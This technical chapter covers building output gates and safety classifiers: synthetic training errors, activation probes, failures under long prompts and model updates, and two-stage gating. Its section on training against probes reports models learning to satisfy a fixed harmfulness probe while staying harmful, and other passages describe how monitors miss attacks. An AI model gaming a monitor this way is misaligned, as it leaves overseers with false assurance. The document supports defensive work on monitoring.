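Labelling a generator's own output gives the gate the right distribution of errors to train on, but finding each error takes more labels as the generator improves. Only 7% of the alarm replies that Batra and colleagues tested were bad, so collecting 1,000 bad ones would take about 14,400 labels. Many developers create bad examples artificially instead.

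Harkous, Groves and Saffari (2020), in *Have Your Text and Use It Too!*, did this at Amazon Alexa for a classifier that checks whether a text matches the data behind it. They started from the generator's training set, where each text came with its data, and damaged the texts in four ways:

- For an omission, they deleted the shortest sentence.
- For a repetition, they copied a sentence to another place in the text.
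- For invented content, they inserted a sentence from a different text.
- For a wrong value, they replaced a value in the text with another one from the same data.

On held-out texts damaged in the same ways, the classifier's F1 score was 97% to 98% across four datasets. Two of the researchers then labelled 120 texts per dataset, a mixture of system outputs and human writing without artificial damage, and the classifier agreed with them on 87.5% to 92.5% of the texts. A drop would be expected if real errors are subtler than a deleted sentence, but some of it may be due to the change of measure from F1 to agreement, or to the researchers' deliberate choice of a sample with many suspected errors.

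The edits were still useful. Hand-written rules, the usual method at the time, matched the researchers' judgments on only 73.3% to 88.3% of texts in the three datasets that had such rules. Using the classifier to choose among the system's candidate texts raised the share that crowd workers judged accurate by 0.7 to 4 percentage points.

All but one of these edits move whole sentences around, but a generator can make errors within a sentence. In tests by Batra and colleagues, a classifier trained on hand-made edits accepted a sentence in which the football club A.C. Chievo Verona "is voiced by" Rolando Maran, its manager.

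### Making errors with language models

Batra and colleagues wanted bad examples closer to what a generator would write, so they used four methods to produce them with language models.

| Method | How it works | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened generator | Train a small network on a quarter of the generator's training data, have it write texts for the other three quarters, and repeat with three other quarters | Mistakes of a poorly trained model |
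| Noisy search | Add random noise to the scores with which the generator chooses its words | Ungrammatical sentences, and some good paraphrases |
| Mask-filling | Put three to seven gaps into a good sentence and have BART, a general language model, fill them | Fluent sentences with wrong content, often in words foreign to the subject |
| Fine-tuned mask-filling | Do the same after training BART to restore damaged sentences from the generator's own training data | Wrong content in the vocabulary of the subject |

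For example, the generator wrote the alarm reply "august 7th. for what time?", which the annotators rejected. The closest bad example from the language models was "july 5th. for what time?", and the closest hand-made edit was "august august. for what time?". A classifier can reject the hand-made edit based on the repeated word alone, but it has to compare the reply with the data to reject "july 5th".

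*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of benchmarks for detecting hallucinations, uses the term "semi-natural" for errors that a model really makes, but under conditions arranged to provoke them. The weakened generator's errors fit this description. The study warns that such data contain too many of the failures those conditions cause. For example, a small network trained on a quarter of the data may repeat itself far more than the finished generator does, and a gate trained on its output will learn more about repetition than it needs.

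### Sorting the manufactured examples

When a language model fills gaps in a sentence, the result is sometimes a good sentence. Labeling that sentence as a bad example in the training data trains the gate to reject good output. Batra and colleagues therefore sorted the synthetic texts before using them.

For the weakened generators, they trained a reverse model that reads a text and predicts the data behind it. If the predicted data matched the original exactly, the text counted as acceptable; otherwise it counted as unacceptable. For the other methods, they used an entailment model, which judges whether one sentence follows from another. If the new sentence and the original each followed from the other, the new one counted as an acceptable paraphrase. If the model was confident that either did not follow from the other, the new sentence counted as unacceptable. They discarded the cases in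 between. For mask-filling, they also kept unacceptable sentences only if the overlap in word sequences with the original was moderate to high, so that the errors would be small.

Sorting with the best check for each dataset raised macro-F1 by 1.4 to 5.1 points, but sorting with other checks sometimes lowered it. On weather reports, sorting by word overlap alone lowered macro-F1 from 76.3 to 70.1. On alarm replies, macro-F1 was 68.4 without sorting, 72.7 with entailment alone, and 66.2 with the combination of entailment and overlap that the team used for its main results. The paper says that leaving out the sorting gave the worst result on all five datasets, but its figures for weather and alarms contradict this.

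The acceptable texts from the sorting step also helped, raising macro-F1 by 0.4 to 4.3 points when added to the training data. Without them, every good example comes from the original training set and every bad one from a machine, so a classifier can do well in training by learning to recognise machine-written text. That doesn't help in a gate, where all the text is machine-written. The paper doesn't test this explanation for the gain, but the problem is likely in any training set built this way.

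### A near-perfect validation score and a poor gate

The table compares gates trained only on hand-made edits with the best gate Batra and colleagues found for each dataset. The last column gives the best gate's area under the ROC curve (the chance that it scores a random good text above a random bad one) on validation data.

| Dataset | Source of the test texts | Macro-F1, hand-made edits | Macro-F1, best gate | Area under the ROC curve, validation |
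|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG (facts from a database) | Systems in a 2017 competition | 76.2 | 78.8 | 97.1 |
| E2E (restaurants) | Weakened generators | 63.1 | 66.3 | 99.3 |
| ViGGO (video games) | Weakened generators | 80.1 | 81.7 | 99.0 |
| Weather | The intended generator | 74.4 | 80.2 | 99.8 |
| Alarm | The intended generator | 48.2 | 66.2 | 99.9 |

The improvement was statistically significant for WebNLG, Weather and Alarm. These gains are somewhat inflated because the team picked the best method for each dataset by its results on the test texts. For developers without labelled outputs for choosing a method, the team recommends combining hand-made edits with fine-tuned mask-filling. This fixed combination gained between 1.1 and 15.9 points. The E2E and ViGGO results are weaker evidence because their test texts came from weakened generators, which also supplied some of the training errors.

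Hand-made edits, weakened generators, noisy search and plain mask-filling, each used alone, produced gates that caught none of the 102 bad alarm replies. Fine-tuned mask-filling was the only method that caught any on its own, about a third. The strict alarm gate described earlier, which caught 93.8% on average over three runs, was trained on hand-made edits mixed with three of the other methods. But a single run with the same mixture, reported in the paper's appendix, caught only 63.8%. This instability suggests that none of the recipes matched the alarm generator's errors closely.

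The validation scores did not reveal the gate's poor performance on real outputs. Alarm had the highest validation area under the curve of the five, 99.9, and the lowest macro-F1 on those outputs. A badly placed threshold can't explain the gap. Macro-F1 does depend on a threshold, unlike the area under the curve, but the team chose the threshold by cross-validation on the test replies themselves. If the gate had ranked those replies as well as it ranked the validation data, cross-validation would have found a threshold that caught nearly all the bad ones. The validation data apparently came from the same process as the training data, so the score showed only that the gate could recognise manufactured errors.

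*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) demonstrates the danger with images. The researchers trained a network on synthetic images with correct labels and real images with inverted labels, and it learned to classify the synthetic images correctly and the real ones incorrectly. They point out that no selection process based only on synthetic data would have detected the errors on real images. They conclude that the two sets of images hardly overlapped, even though the synthetic ones came from modern image generators.

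A developer who trains a gate on synthetic errors therefore needs labelled real outputs to test it, but may not need many. The 102 bad alarm replies were enough to show that a gate trained on hand-made edits caught nothing. When Batra and colleagues trained classifiers on the labelled test sets instead, holding back a fifth at a time for testing, those classifiers scored 5 to 27 points lower than the gates trained on synthetic data. They did not try training on a mix of the two.

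A better-trained gate also makes little difference when the generator is strong. In *Structure-to-Text Generation with Self-Training, Acceptability Classifiers and Context-Conditioning*, Bakshi, Batra and colleagues (2021) trained gates with fine-tuned mask-filling and applied them to the output of a large version of BART on three datasets. The gates changed the chosen response in only 234 cases. An entailment model judged 185 of the new responses to be paraphrases of the human-written reference, compared with 183 of the ones they replaced. Some changes were real improvements, such as replacing a response that asked whether the user needed "a Psychiatrist or a Psychiatrist", but about as many made the response worse.

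### Safety classifiers that learn from synthetic text

Unsafe responses are harder to collect than bad alarm replies, because models with good safety training seldom write them. At Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built their training set largely from text by language models:

1. The developers write a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content that the system should allow or block. For chemical weapons, the list blocks help with obtaining restricted chemicals and allows explanations of high-school chemistry.
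2. A model without safety training writes requests for every category, and then both a harmful and a harmless response to each request.
3. Another model removes any refusals that have slipped in.
4. Further models translate and paraphrase the texts and combine them with known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.
5. The developers add ordinary harmless text from contractors.

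Step 3 serves the same purpose as Batra and colleagues' sorting. If a refusal stayed among the harmful responses, the classifier would learn to block refusals. Step 2 uses the written rules for both harmful and harmless content, so that the classifier can compare harmless chemistry with harmful chemistry.

In automated tests with jailbreaks that were not in the training data, a system with input and output classifiers refused over 95% of attacks, compared with 14% without them. People provided a harder test because they could invent new attacks. Anthropic invited 405 participants to attack an early version, and in an estimated 3,000 hours or more, none of them found a method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. That version also refused far more harmless requests than later ones, too many for use in a product.

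Using a model without safety training in step 2 avoids refusals. *ToxiGAN* (2026) reports that GPT-4 and Llama 3 often refuse or fail to write explicitly toxic text, even with carefully designed prompts. Its method for generating toxic training text instead steers a smaller generator away from neutral sentences. When labelled data were scarce, classifiers trained with its samples often did as well as classifiers given more real examples.

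Toxic text from language models can also be too uniform. *Lessons Learned from Generation of Toxic Texts with LLMs* (2025) found it repetitive and less varied than human insults. The researchers used the generated toxic text to train models that rewrite rude text politely, and had GPT-4.1 compare their output with that of a model trained on human data. In the comparison with the widest gap, GPT-4.1 preferred the output of the model trained on human data 62% of the time, excluding ties. Uniform training data might harm a classifier less than a rewriting model, since a classifier only has to recognise insults, but it can't learn to recognise those missing from its training data.

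*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) addresses the same weakness when training a family of small open classifiers for user prompts. Its developers argue that freely generated prompts are too clean and too alike, which makes a classifier look more accurate than it will be with real users. They had the generating model imitate the style of real collections of text, and paired every harmful subcategory with harmless prompts on the same topic and in the same vocabulary. Because keywords can't separate these pairs, the classifier has to learn the difference in intent. The version with 0.8 billion parameters missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones on average across seven benchmarks, and had a higher average F1 than open guards up to 30 times its size. An output gate could use the same pairing, with responses in place of prompts.

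### When synthetic training carries over

Synthetic errors sometimes prepare a classifier well for real ones. *HalluPeer* (2026) trains detectors to find false claims in scientific peer reviews, using reviews into which the language model Qwen3-32B had inserted errors. When Mistral and Llama models inserted the test errors, the detectors' F1 score changed by only 0.01 to 0.02. But the instructions and the list of error types stayed the same, so this test shows only that the detectors did not rely on patterns specific to Qwen3-32B's errors.

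The researchers also found 20 real errors in 1,161 authentic reviews, and the best detector caught all of them. With so few cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. It also flagged 22.1% of the sound reviews, or about 250, so only one flag in 14 was correct. An editor who wants a list of reviews to check might accept that, but a gate that withheld every flagged text would block more than a fifth of the sound ones. The result doesn't show how many of the 20 errors the detector would catch at a false alarm rate of 1%.

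A 2025 talk at ICML's *Actionable Interpretability* workshop leaves the same question open. The speakers trained probes on synthetic conversations to detect exchanges with high stakes for the user. On real conversations, the probes' average area under the ROC curve was above 0.91. If the scores of both classes followed bell curves of equal width, an area of 0.91 would mean catching about a third of the high-stakes exchanges at a 1% false alarm rate. That is enough to select conversations for closer review, but too weak for a strict gate with no further check.

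*HAD* (2025), which presents a family of hallucination detectors trained mainly on synthetic errors, says that such errors can't capture the full variety of natural ones. It uses them anyway because natural errors are expensive to label and occur in whatever proportions the generator produces.

### Training on another model's outputs

Many safety classifiers are trained on responses from a different model than the one they later check. Liu and colleagues tested classifiers on ten models' responses to jailbreak attacks. The stricter version of NVIDIA's Aegis had an F1 score of 89.3 on responses from Zephyr but 31.2 on responses from Llama 2. WildGuard's scores ranged only from 80.0 to 94.5. Liu and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the training data, because Aegis was trained on responses from one model, Mistral, and WildGuard on responses from several. Zephyr is a retrained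 version of Mistral, which fits their explanation.

Other results fit this pattern less well. The first Llama Guard was trained on responses from Llama models, yet its lowest score, 44.4, was on responses from Llama 2. Llama Guard 2 was also trained on Llama responses, but its scores varied less between models than those of a guard trained on a wider mix.

The base rate probably accounts for part of the pattern, as it did with the weather generators. Llama 2 refuses readily, so few of its responses are likely to be unsafe, and F1 falls as unsafe responses become rarer. A guard that catches 80% of unsafe responses and flags 10% of safe ones has an F1 of 84 if half the responses are unsafe, and 59 if a tenth are. Every guard in the comparison scored lower on Llama 2 than on Zephyr, including those that had learned from many models. A developer can tell whether a guard has trouble with a particular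 generator's errors by comparing its miss rate and false block rate across generators, instead of its F1 score.

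## Live traffic that differs from the training data, and two-stage gates

A gate trained on its generator's own errors can still fail in use. Users may send longer or stranger prompts than the developer collected, and the developer may replace the generator. Researchers call such differences between training data and real use distribution shift. The case for a strict gate depends on whether precision measured on test data holds in use, and therefore on how much these shifts change the gate's error rates.

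### Prompts far longer than the training examples

Kramár and colleagues measured how their cyberattack probes for Gemini perform when prompts become much longer. Those probes screen prompts, not outputs, so the results are only indirect evidence about output gates. But a probe on outputs also has to combine the scores of many tokens (words or parts of words) into one decision, so a long report or program poses the same problem as a long prompt.

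The team trained its probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short. It made the long test prompts by combining short requests with whole code repositories, and the harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. It chose the thresholds using only short prompts.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
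| Attention: weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Redesigned: highest average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, switched to maximum scores after training | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Maximum scores throughout, 20 scorers | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |

All six probes look similar on short prompts. A developer who tested only short prompts could have chosen a probe that misses nearly every long attack, or one that flags four out of five harmless long prompts.

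Training on long prompts solved the problem but made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the chips' memory. The redesigned probe did almost as well after training only on short prompts, missing 3.0% of long attacks. That is probably seven misses out of 231, since most of the published rates for long attacks correspond to whole numbers out of 231. If so, the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 6%, and the true gap between the two probes could be close to zero.

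Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted to do the same job, also had trouble with long prompts. It missed 11.4% of short attacks and 55.4% of long ones. The larger Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.6% of short attacks and 6.1% of long ones. The redesign didn't help with every kind of shift. The redesigned probe missed 26% of attacks in conversations with several turns, and the training set contained only 41 such examples.

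### Why averages miss attacks and maximums cause false alarms

A linear probe gives each token a score and averages the scores. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores +4, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags a prompt whose average is above 0. If a prompt of 100 tokens contains 50 harmful ones, the average is 1.5 and the probe flags it. If a prompt of 900,000 tokens contains the same 50, the average is −0.9997, barely above the −1 of a completely harmless prompt, and the probe does not flag it.

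An attention probe gives each token a weight as well as a score, so that suspicious tokens count for more. If a harmful token weighs 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one, the 50 harmful tokens carry 99.9% of the weight in the short prompt. In the long prompt they carry about 5%, the weighted average is −0.74, and the probe misses the attack. A weight of 1,000 is more than enough for short prompts, so training on those doesn't push it any higher. (Kramár and colleagues write that this probe raises too many false alarms on long prompts, but in their results it raised none and missed most of the attacks.)

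Taking the highest token score avoids dilution, because the harmful request then counts the same however much text surrounds it. But a stray high score on a harmless token also counts in full, and a longer text has more chances to contain one. If a share ε of harmless tokens scores above the threshold, the chance that a harmless text of *n* tokens triggers a false alarm is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

If each token has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 0.01% for 100 tokens and 59% for 900,000. This calculation treats tokens as independent, but neighbouring tokens are related, so the real increase would be smaller. Using more scorers also makes false alarms more likely, because these probes add up the highest score from each. The version with 20 scorers flagged 82.1% of harmless long prompts, compared with 7.8% for the version with the standard number. Some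 of that difference may be due to chance, because probes of this type varied a lot between training runs.

The redesigned probe combines the two methods. It computes a weighted average over every stretch of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest of these averages. A harmful request usually scores high for many tokens in a row, while an accidental spike lasts one or two, so the average smooths it out.

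Cunningham and colleagues smooth the scores of Anthropic's probes for the same reason. They average over 16 tokens in training and use a running average in deployment, which requires storing only one number. The amount of smoothing matters. When Kramár and colleagues tried a running average in which the newest token counts for half, the probe flagged 13.6% of harmless long prompts, probably because that average was still too close to a maximum.

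### Adding examples from actual use

A developer can also reduce the shift by training on some of the texts the gate will screen. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) measures how many such texts a probe needs. Its probes, like those in the workshop talk described earlier, learned to detect high-stakes conversations from synthetic examples, in this case written by GPT-4o. The team tested them on six outside datasets, including medical records and messages about mental health.

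Training on synthetic data led to some odd errors. One probe rated a message high-stakes because its writer had gone through "emergency exit doors" to collect a food delivery. When the team deleted the word "emergency", the rating changed to low-stakes.

For the datasets with spare examples, the team continued training the probes on labelled conversations from the same source as the test data. As few as 32 conversations, half of them high-stakes, clearly improved the ranking. With more, the probes outperformed the best prompted language model, Llama 3.3 70B. Even with 256 real examples, probes trained on both real and synthetic data did better than probes trained on real data alone. Training on the synthetic data first and then the real data worked slightly better than mixing them from the start.

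This fills a gap left by Batra and colleagues, who had trained gates on synthetic errors and on real outputs but never on both together. It also suggests that adding data from elsewhere isn't always harmful, though it was when Challa and colleagues added student essays to weather reports. The synthetic conversations at least contained the property the probe had to detect, while the essays mostly contained different mistakes from those in the weather reports.

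The comparison with language models favours the probes because the team didn't train any language model on the same real examples. GPT-4o also labelled both the training and test conversations, and the team discarded the ambiguous ones. The gain is in the area under the ROC curve, so it may be smaller at strict thresholds.

Finding 32 examples may also be hard when faults are rare, because half of the examples have to be positive cases. If one output in 10,000 is unsafe, a developer would have to label about 160,000 random outputs to find 16 unsafe ones. For common faults such as bad grammar, a few dozen outputs would be enough.

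### When the developer updates the generator

Replacing the generator can change a gate's input. The new model writes different texts, with different errors. If the gate is a probe, the new model also produces different activations, even for the same text.

The evidence on gates that read only text is mixed. *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection* (2024) trained detectors on errors from one generator and tested them on errors from others. On one set of dialogues, the score fell from 0.977 to 0.651 for a detector based on Llama 2 13B and from 0.932 to 0.814 for one based on the 70B version.

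Newer detectors lose less performance when the generator changes. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one trained only on GPT-4o-mini's mistakes in mathematics that worked about as well on text from Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B. The detectors in *HalluPeer* were similarly stable. Stronger base models may explain the improvement, since the larger Llama detector also lost less than the smaller one. All these tests kept the task the same, but a new generator often comes with new uses.

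A classifier that reads activations may transfer to another model's text but not to another model's activations. *CHORD* (2026) reports that hallucination detectors trained on one language model typically fail on another and need retraining or redesign. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) finds that probes trained on one model's text also detect errors in text by other models. These results are compatible because the probe in the second paper stays attached to its original model, which reads the other model's text, so only the text changes. When a developer updates a generator that has a probe attached, both the text and the activations change.

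Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested how routine updates to two small open models affected probes. The area under the ROC curve fell by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases after quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision, but in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning. Probes for personal information degraded most and probes for refusals least.

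For harmfulness probes, the median drop in area under the curve was only 0.024, but recall at a 1% false alarm rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points. A small drop in area can therefore mean a serious loss of recall for a strict gate. Retraining the probes on the updated models recovered most of the loss, which suggests that the activations still contained the information in a different form.

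Duan mainly measures how well a probe ranks texts, but a threshold can fail even when the probe still ranks texts well. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* tested this in 18 cases. In each, the researchers set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the model without changing the probe or threshold. The false alarm rate at least doubled in 10 cases. In the worst case, an update from the base version of Mistral 7B to its chat version, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The area under the ROC curve, which measures ranking, fell by less than 0.006.

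A shift in the scores alone can cause this. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of them lies about 2.3 standard deviations above their average. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.0 standard deviation above the new average, and about 15% of harmless prompts exceed it. The scores of harmful prompts rise by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change. In the actual updates, both the average and the spread of the scores changed, and together these changes explained most of the results.

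The scores can also move down. One of the 18 cases was an update from one chat version of Mistral 7B to the next. The false alarm rate fell to about a twentieth of its earlier value, and the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. Users would have noticed only fewer refusals. The ranking hardly changed here either, so a developer who checked only the area under the curve would have missed both failures.

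Safety training can disturb a safety probe more than other training does. In one experiment, Mistral 7B was fine-tuned for 25 steps on general instructions and, separately, on safety examples. At the worst-affected layer, the probe's false alarm rate was 1.6 times its target after the general training and 21 times its target after the safety training.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, applied probes from four base models to newer models derived from them. The probes still separated harmful from harmless prompts. But *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* points out that the transferred probes, at their default threshold, flagged more harmless prompts that sound harmful.

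The developer can easily repair the threshold by running a stored set of harmless prompts through the updated model and moving the threshold to the point where 1% of them score above it. With 1,000 stored prompts, this brought the average false alarm rate to between 0.98% and 1.02% in all nine cases the researchers tried. Moving the threshold doesn't restore the probe's ability to recognise harm. In the worst Mistral case, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after the repair. Measuring that loss requires labelled harmful examples.

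An output gate needs one more step when the generator changes, because the prompts stay the same but the stored responses show how the old generator wrote. The developer should run the stored prompts through the new generator, label the new responses, and use the acceptable ones to set the threshold.

### When training rewards the generator for passing the gate

A gate's score can also be used to train the generator to produce outputs that pass. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests this with probes for harmfulness, on two small models that comply with harmful requests. The models wrote responses, the probe scored the models' activations, and training adjusted the models to get better scores.

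When the probe stayed fixed, the models learned to satisfy it without behaving better. The probe's penalty fell to zero, but an automatic judge still gave the responses a harmfulness score above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training had moved the activations to the side of the probe's boundary that counts as safe, so a gate using that probe would have accepted these responses.

When the researchers kept updating the probe during training, the responses did become less harmful, but many were garbled and hardly any were plain refusals. New probes trained on the finished models separated harmful from harmless text about as well as probes on the original models had, so the tuning had not hidden the information from every probe. A developer who tunes a generator on a gate's score should check the result with a newly trained gate and with people's judgments, because the old gate's test results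 no longer apply.

### Why the first stage may raise many false alarms

The best probe that McKenzie and colleagues tested caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations when it could flag no more than 1% of the others, and the best language model caught 55%. They conclude that neither is good enough to act alone if false alarms affect users. The probes caught far more at false alarm rates of 20% to 40%. A gate can't withhold that many good outputs, but it can send everything the probe flags to a second check.

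A two-stage gate does this, with a cheap classifier choosing which outputs a more expensive one judges. Let the first stage catch a share *c*₁ of unacceptable outputs and flag a share *f*₁ of acceptable ones. Of the outputs that reach it, let the second stage catch a share *c*₂ of the unacceptable ones and reject a share *f*₂ of the acceptable ones. Then

share of unacceptable outputs caught = *c*₁ · *c*₂

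false block rate = *f*₁ · *f*₂

If a two-stage gate screens a million outputs, of which 100 are unsafe, the first stage might flag 98 of the unsafe ones and 5% of the rest, about 50,000 safe outputs. If the second stage then rejects 95 of the 98 and 1% of the 50,000, the gate catches 95% of the unsafe outputs with a false block rate of 0.05%. The first stage alone would have withheld about 50,000 safe outputs instead of 500.

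A first-stage false alarm usually wastes only computing time, but a miss is final because the second stage never receives the output. Anthropic therefore chose its first threshold for recall and its second to limit refusals. The second stage needs testing on outputs that the first has flagged. These are harder to judge than ordinary outputs, so its false block rate on them, *f*₂, is usually higher than its false block rate on all traffic.

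A two-stage gate also tolerates distribution shifts that cause false alarms in its first stage better than shifts that cause misses. If its first stage were the probe that flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, the developer would pay for many unnecessary checks, but few users would notice. If it were the attention probe that missed 88% of long attacks, the whole gate could catch at most 12% of them, however good the second stage was. The same applies to updates. If the false alarm rate rises from 1% to 15%, the second stage costs about 15 times as much, and the developer can see this without labelling anything. A fall in the share of escalated outputs looks like a saving, but it may mean that the first stage has started to miss harmful outputs.

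### One threshold or two

In the simplest version, the first stage has one threshold. The gate accepts everything below it and escalates everything above it. A second, higher threshold can save more computing by letting the cheap classifier reject the clearest cases alone. Kramár and colleagues divide the scores this way:

| Score from the probe | What happens |
|---|---|
| At or below the lower threshold | The gate accepts |
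| Between the thresholds | A larger language model decides |
| At or above the upper threshold | The gate rejects |

To choose the two thresholds, the developer starts from a gate that sends every prompt to the larger model. Accepting the lowest-scoring prompts or rejecting the highest-scoring ones without consulting that model saves calls to it. A step at one end doesn't affect the other end, so the developer can keep taking whichever step adds the least error per call saved. Some steps reduce the error, because the probe is right about some prompts that the larger model gets wrong.

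With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the larger model, the combination had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Error was lowest when only a small share of the prompts went to Flash (8% according to the paper's main text, about 3% according to an appendix). The uncertainty intervals mostly overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the reduction in error.

An upper threshold is risky if the probe is sometimes confident and wrong, because nothing corrects the false alarms above it. When harm is rare, it also saves few second-stage checks, because few outputs score that high.

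McKenzie and colleagues instead select the doubtful cases by ranking all conversations by the probe's score and sending a fixed share from the middle to a language model. They then average the two scores. With one of the models, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, this performed as well as the model alone while using it on only 40% of conversations. The method suits their test sets, where half the conversations are high-stakes and the two classes meet in the middle of the ranking. In traffic where one output in 10,000 is unsafe, the middle would consist almost entirely of harmless outputs. The doubtful cases would be near the top, so the thresholds would have to be there too.

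### Anthropic's two-stage gate in shadow deployment

Cunningham and colleagues built their final two-stage gate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first stage is a probe that reads Sonnet's activations while Sonnet writes. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier, made from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the response together with the prompt. The final score is a weighted average, 55% from the probe and 45% from the second classifier, and the probe alone can't cause a refusal.

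Averaging the probe's score with a text classifier's helps because the two make different mistakes. On a set of test conversations, the probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

The compute saved depends on how much traffic reaches each stage. In an earlier version, both stages were language models. The first used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the second stage on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, that version takes 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, most of it in the first stage. A probe adds almost no compute because Sonnet computes the activations anyway. With a probe as the first stage and 5.5% of traffic escalated, the total is about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth as much.

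The final gate used about one-fortieth of the computing needed by a single classifier that reads every exchange. A newer second-stage classifier with a more efficient pipeline accounted for about a factor of three of that reduction, and the two stages and the probe accounted for the rest. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, puts the gate's computing at roughly 1% of that needed to run the larger Claude Opus 4.

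The team measured these rates in a shadow deployment from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. In a shadow deployment, the new gate scores real traffic, with its real mix of prompts and base rate, and the developer records what the gate would have done. Its decisions don't affect what users see, so its mistakes don't harm anyone. The developer can measure how much traffic the gate would escalate and refuse, and what that would cost, but not how users would react to refusals, for example by rephrasing and trying again. The test also doesn't reveal harmful outputs that the gate missed.

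The probe escalated 5.5% of the traffic, and the complete gate would have refused 0.05%, so about one in 110 escalated exchanges would have ended in a refusal. The table compares this gate with three that the team built earlier.

| Gate | Computing cost (older gate = 100) | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older gate: separate classifiers for prompts and responses | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
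| Two stages, both language models | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but in the paper it is the share of all queries refused, rightly or wrongly, so mistaken refusals make up at most 0.05% of all queries.

Two gates that use more compute than the final gate refused fewer queries. In a million queries, the final gate would refuse 500, compared with 360 for the two-stage gate without a probe. The extra 140 could be harmful exchanges that the other gate missed or harmless ones that the final gate blocked, and the totals don't separate the two. The gates also protected different Claude models, so part of the difference may come from differences in traffic.

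To compare misses, the team counted the attack methods that drew harmful answers to more than five of eight test questions. Its paid attackers found one such method in 198,000 attempts against the final gate, five in 569,000 against the two-stage gate without a probe, and two in 226,000 against the single classifier. The final gate had the lowest rate, but with so few successes the difference could easily be chance.

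## Retry, repair, template or refusal: what replaces a rejected output

The stricter the gate, the more users see whatever replaces a rejected output. Developers have five main options.

| Replacement | Worth to the user | How it goes wrong | Delay and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the same generator | As much as a good first draft | A bad draft passes the gate | One more draft and check per attempt |
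| Repair | Almost as much as a good draft | The editor misses the fault or adds a new one | One edit and another check |
| Backup system | Depends on the backup | The backup makes the same mistake | One run of a second system, which someone has to maintain |
| Template | A plain answer, if the request fits one | The data are missing or wrong | Almost none in use, but people have to write and check it |
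| Refusal or change of subject | Little, unless it explains or partly helps | It turns away someone with a harmless request | Almost none |

### Retrying until a draft passes

The simplest replacement is another draft from the same generator. Suppose the gate has the weather filter's error rates, so it accepts 72.8% of good drafts and 2% of bad ones, and only 5% of the drafts for a hard input are good. Each draft has a 3.64% chance of being good and accepted (0.05 × 0.728) and a 1.9% chance of being bad and accepted (0.95 × 0.02), so the gate accepts 5.54% of drafts. A system that retries until one passes needs about 18 drafts on average, and the draft it shows is bad 34% of the time (1.9 / 5.54).

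Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. Let *a* be the chance that a draft is both good and accepted, and *s* the chance that the gate accepts it at all. If the system stops after *N* drafts, then

chance that the user sees a good draft = (*a* / *s*) · (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ)

Replacing *a* with *s* − *a* gives the chance of seeing a bad draft. The table shows this calculation for the hard input and for an easy one, for which 90% of drafts are good.

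| Most drafts allowed | Hard input: good shown | Hard input: bad shown | Easy input: good shown | Easy input: bad shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 1.9% | 65.5% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 10.3% | 5.4% | 95.7% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 28.5% | 14.9% | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| No limit | 65.7% | 34.3% | 99.7% | 0.3% |

In the remaining cases, the user gets the fallback. With a single draft, this happens for 94.5% of hard inputs, which protects users from the generator's worst drafts. Unlimited retries remove that protection because every hard input eventually ends in an accepted draft, and the precision of accepted drafts for a given input stays the same.

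Suppose 900 of every 1,000 requests are easy and 100 are hard. With one draft each, users see 593 good answers and about 4 bad ones. Allowing three drafts raises the totals to 871 good and 8 bad. Removing the limit adds only 92 good answers and raises the number of bad ones to 37. The system should therefore cap retries and then use the fallback.

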